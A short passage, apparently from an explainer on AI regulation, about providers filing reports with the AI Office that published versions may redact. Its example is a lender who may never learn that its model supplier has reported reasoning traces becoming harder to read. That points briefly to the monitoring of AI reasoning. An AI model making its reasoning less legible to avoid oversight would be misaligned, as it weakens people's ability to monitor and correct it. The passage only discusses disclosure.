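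Companies send the reports to the AI Office and can leave sensitive details out of any version they publish. A lender choosing a model may therefore never learn that its supplier has told the AI Office that the traces are getting harder to read. The lender would have to ask the supplier directly and put the answer in the contract.
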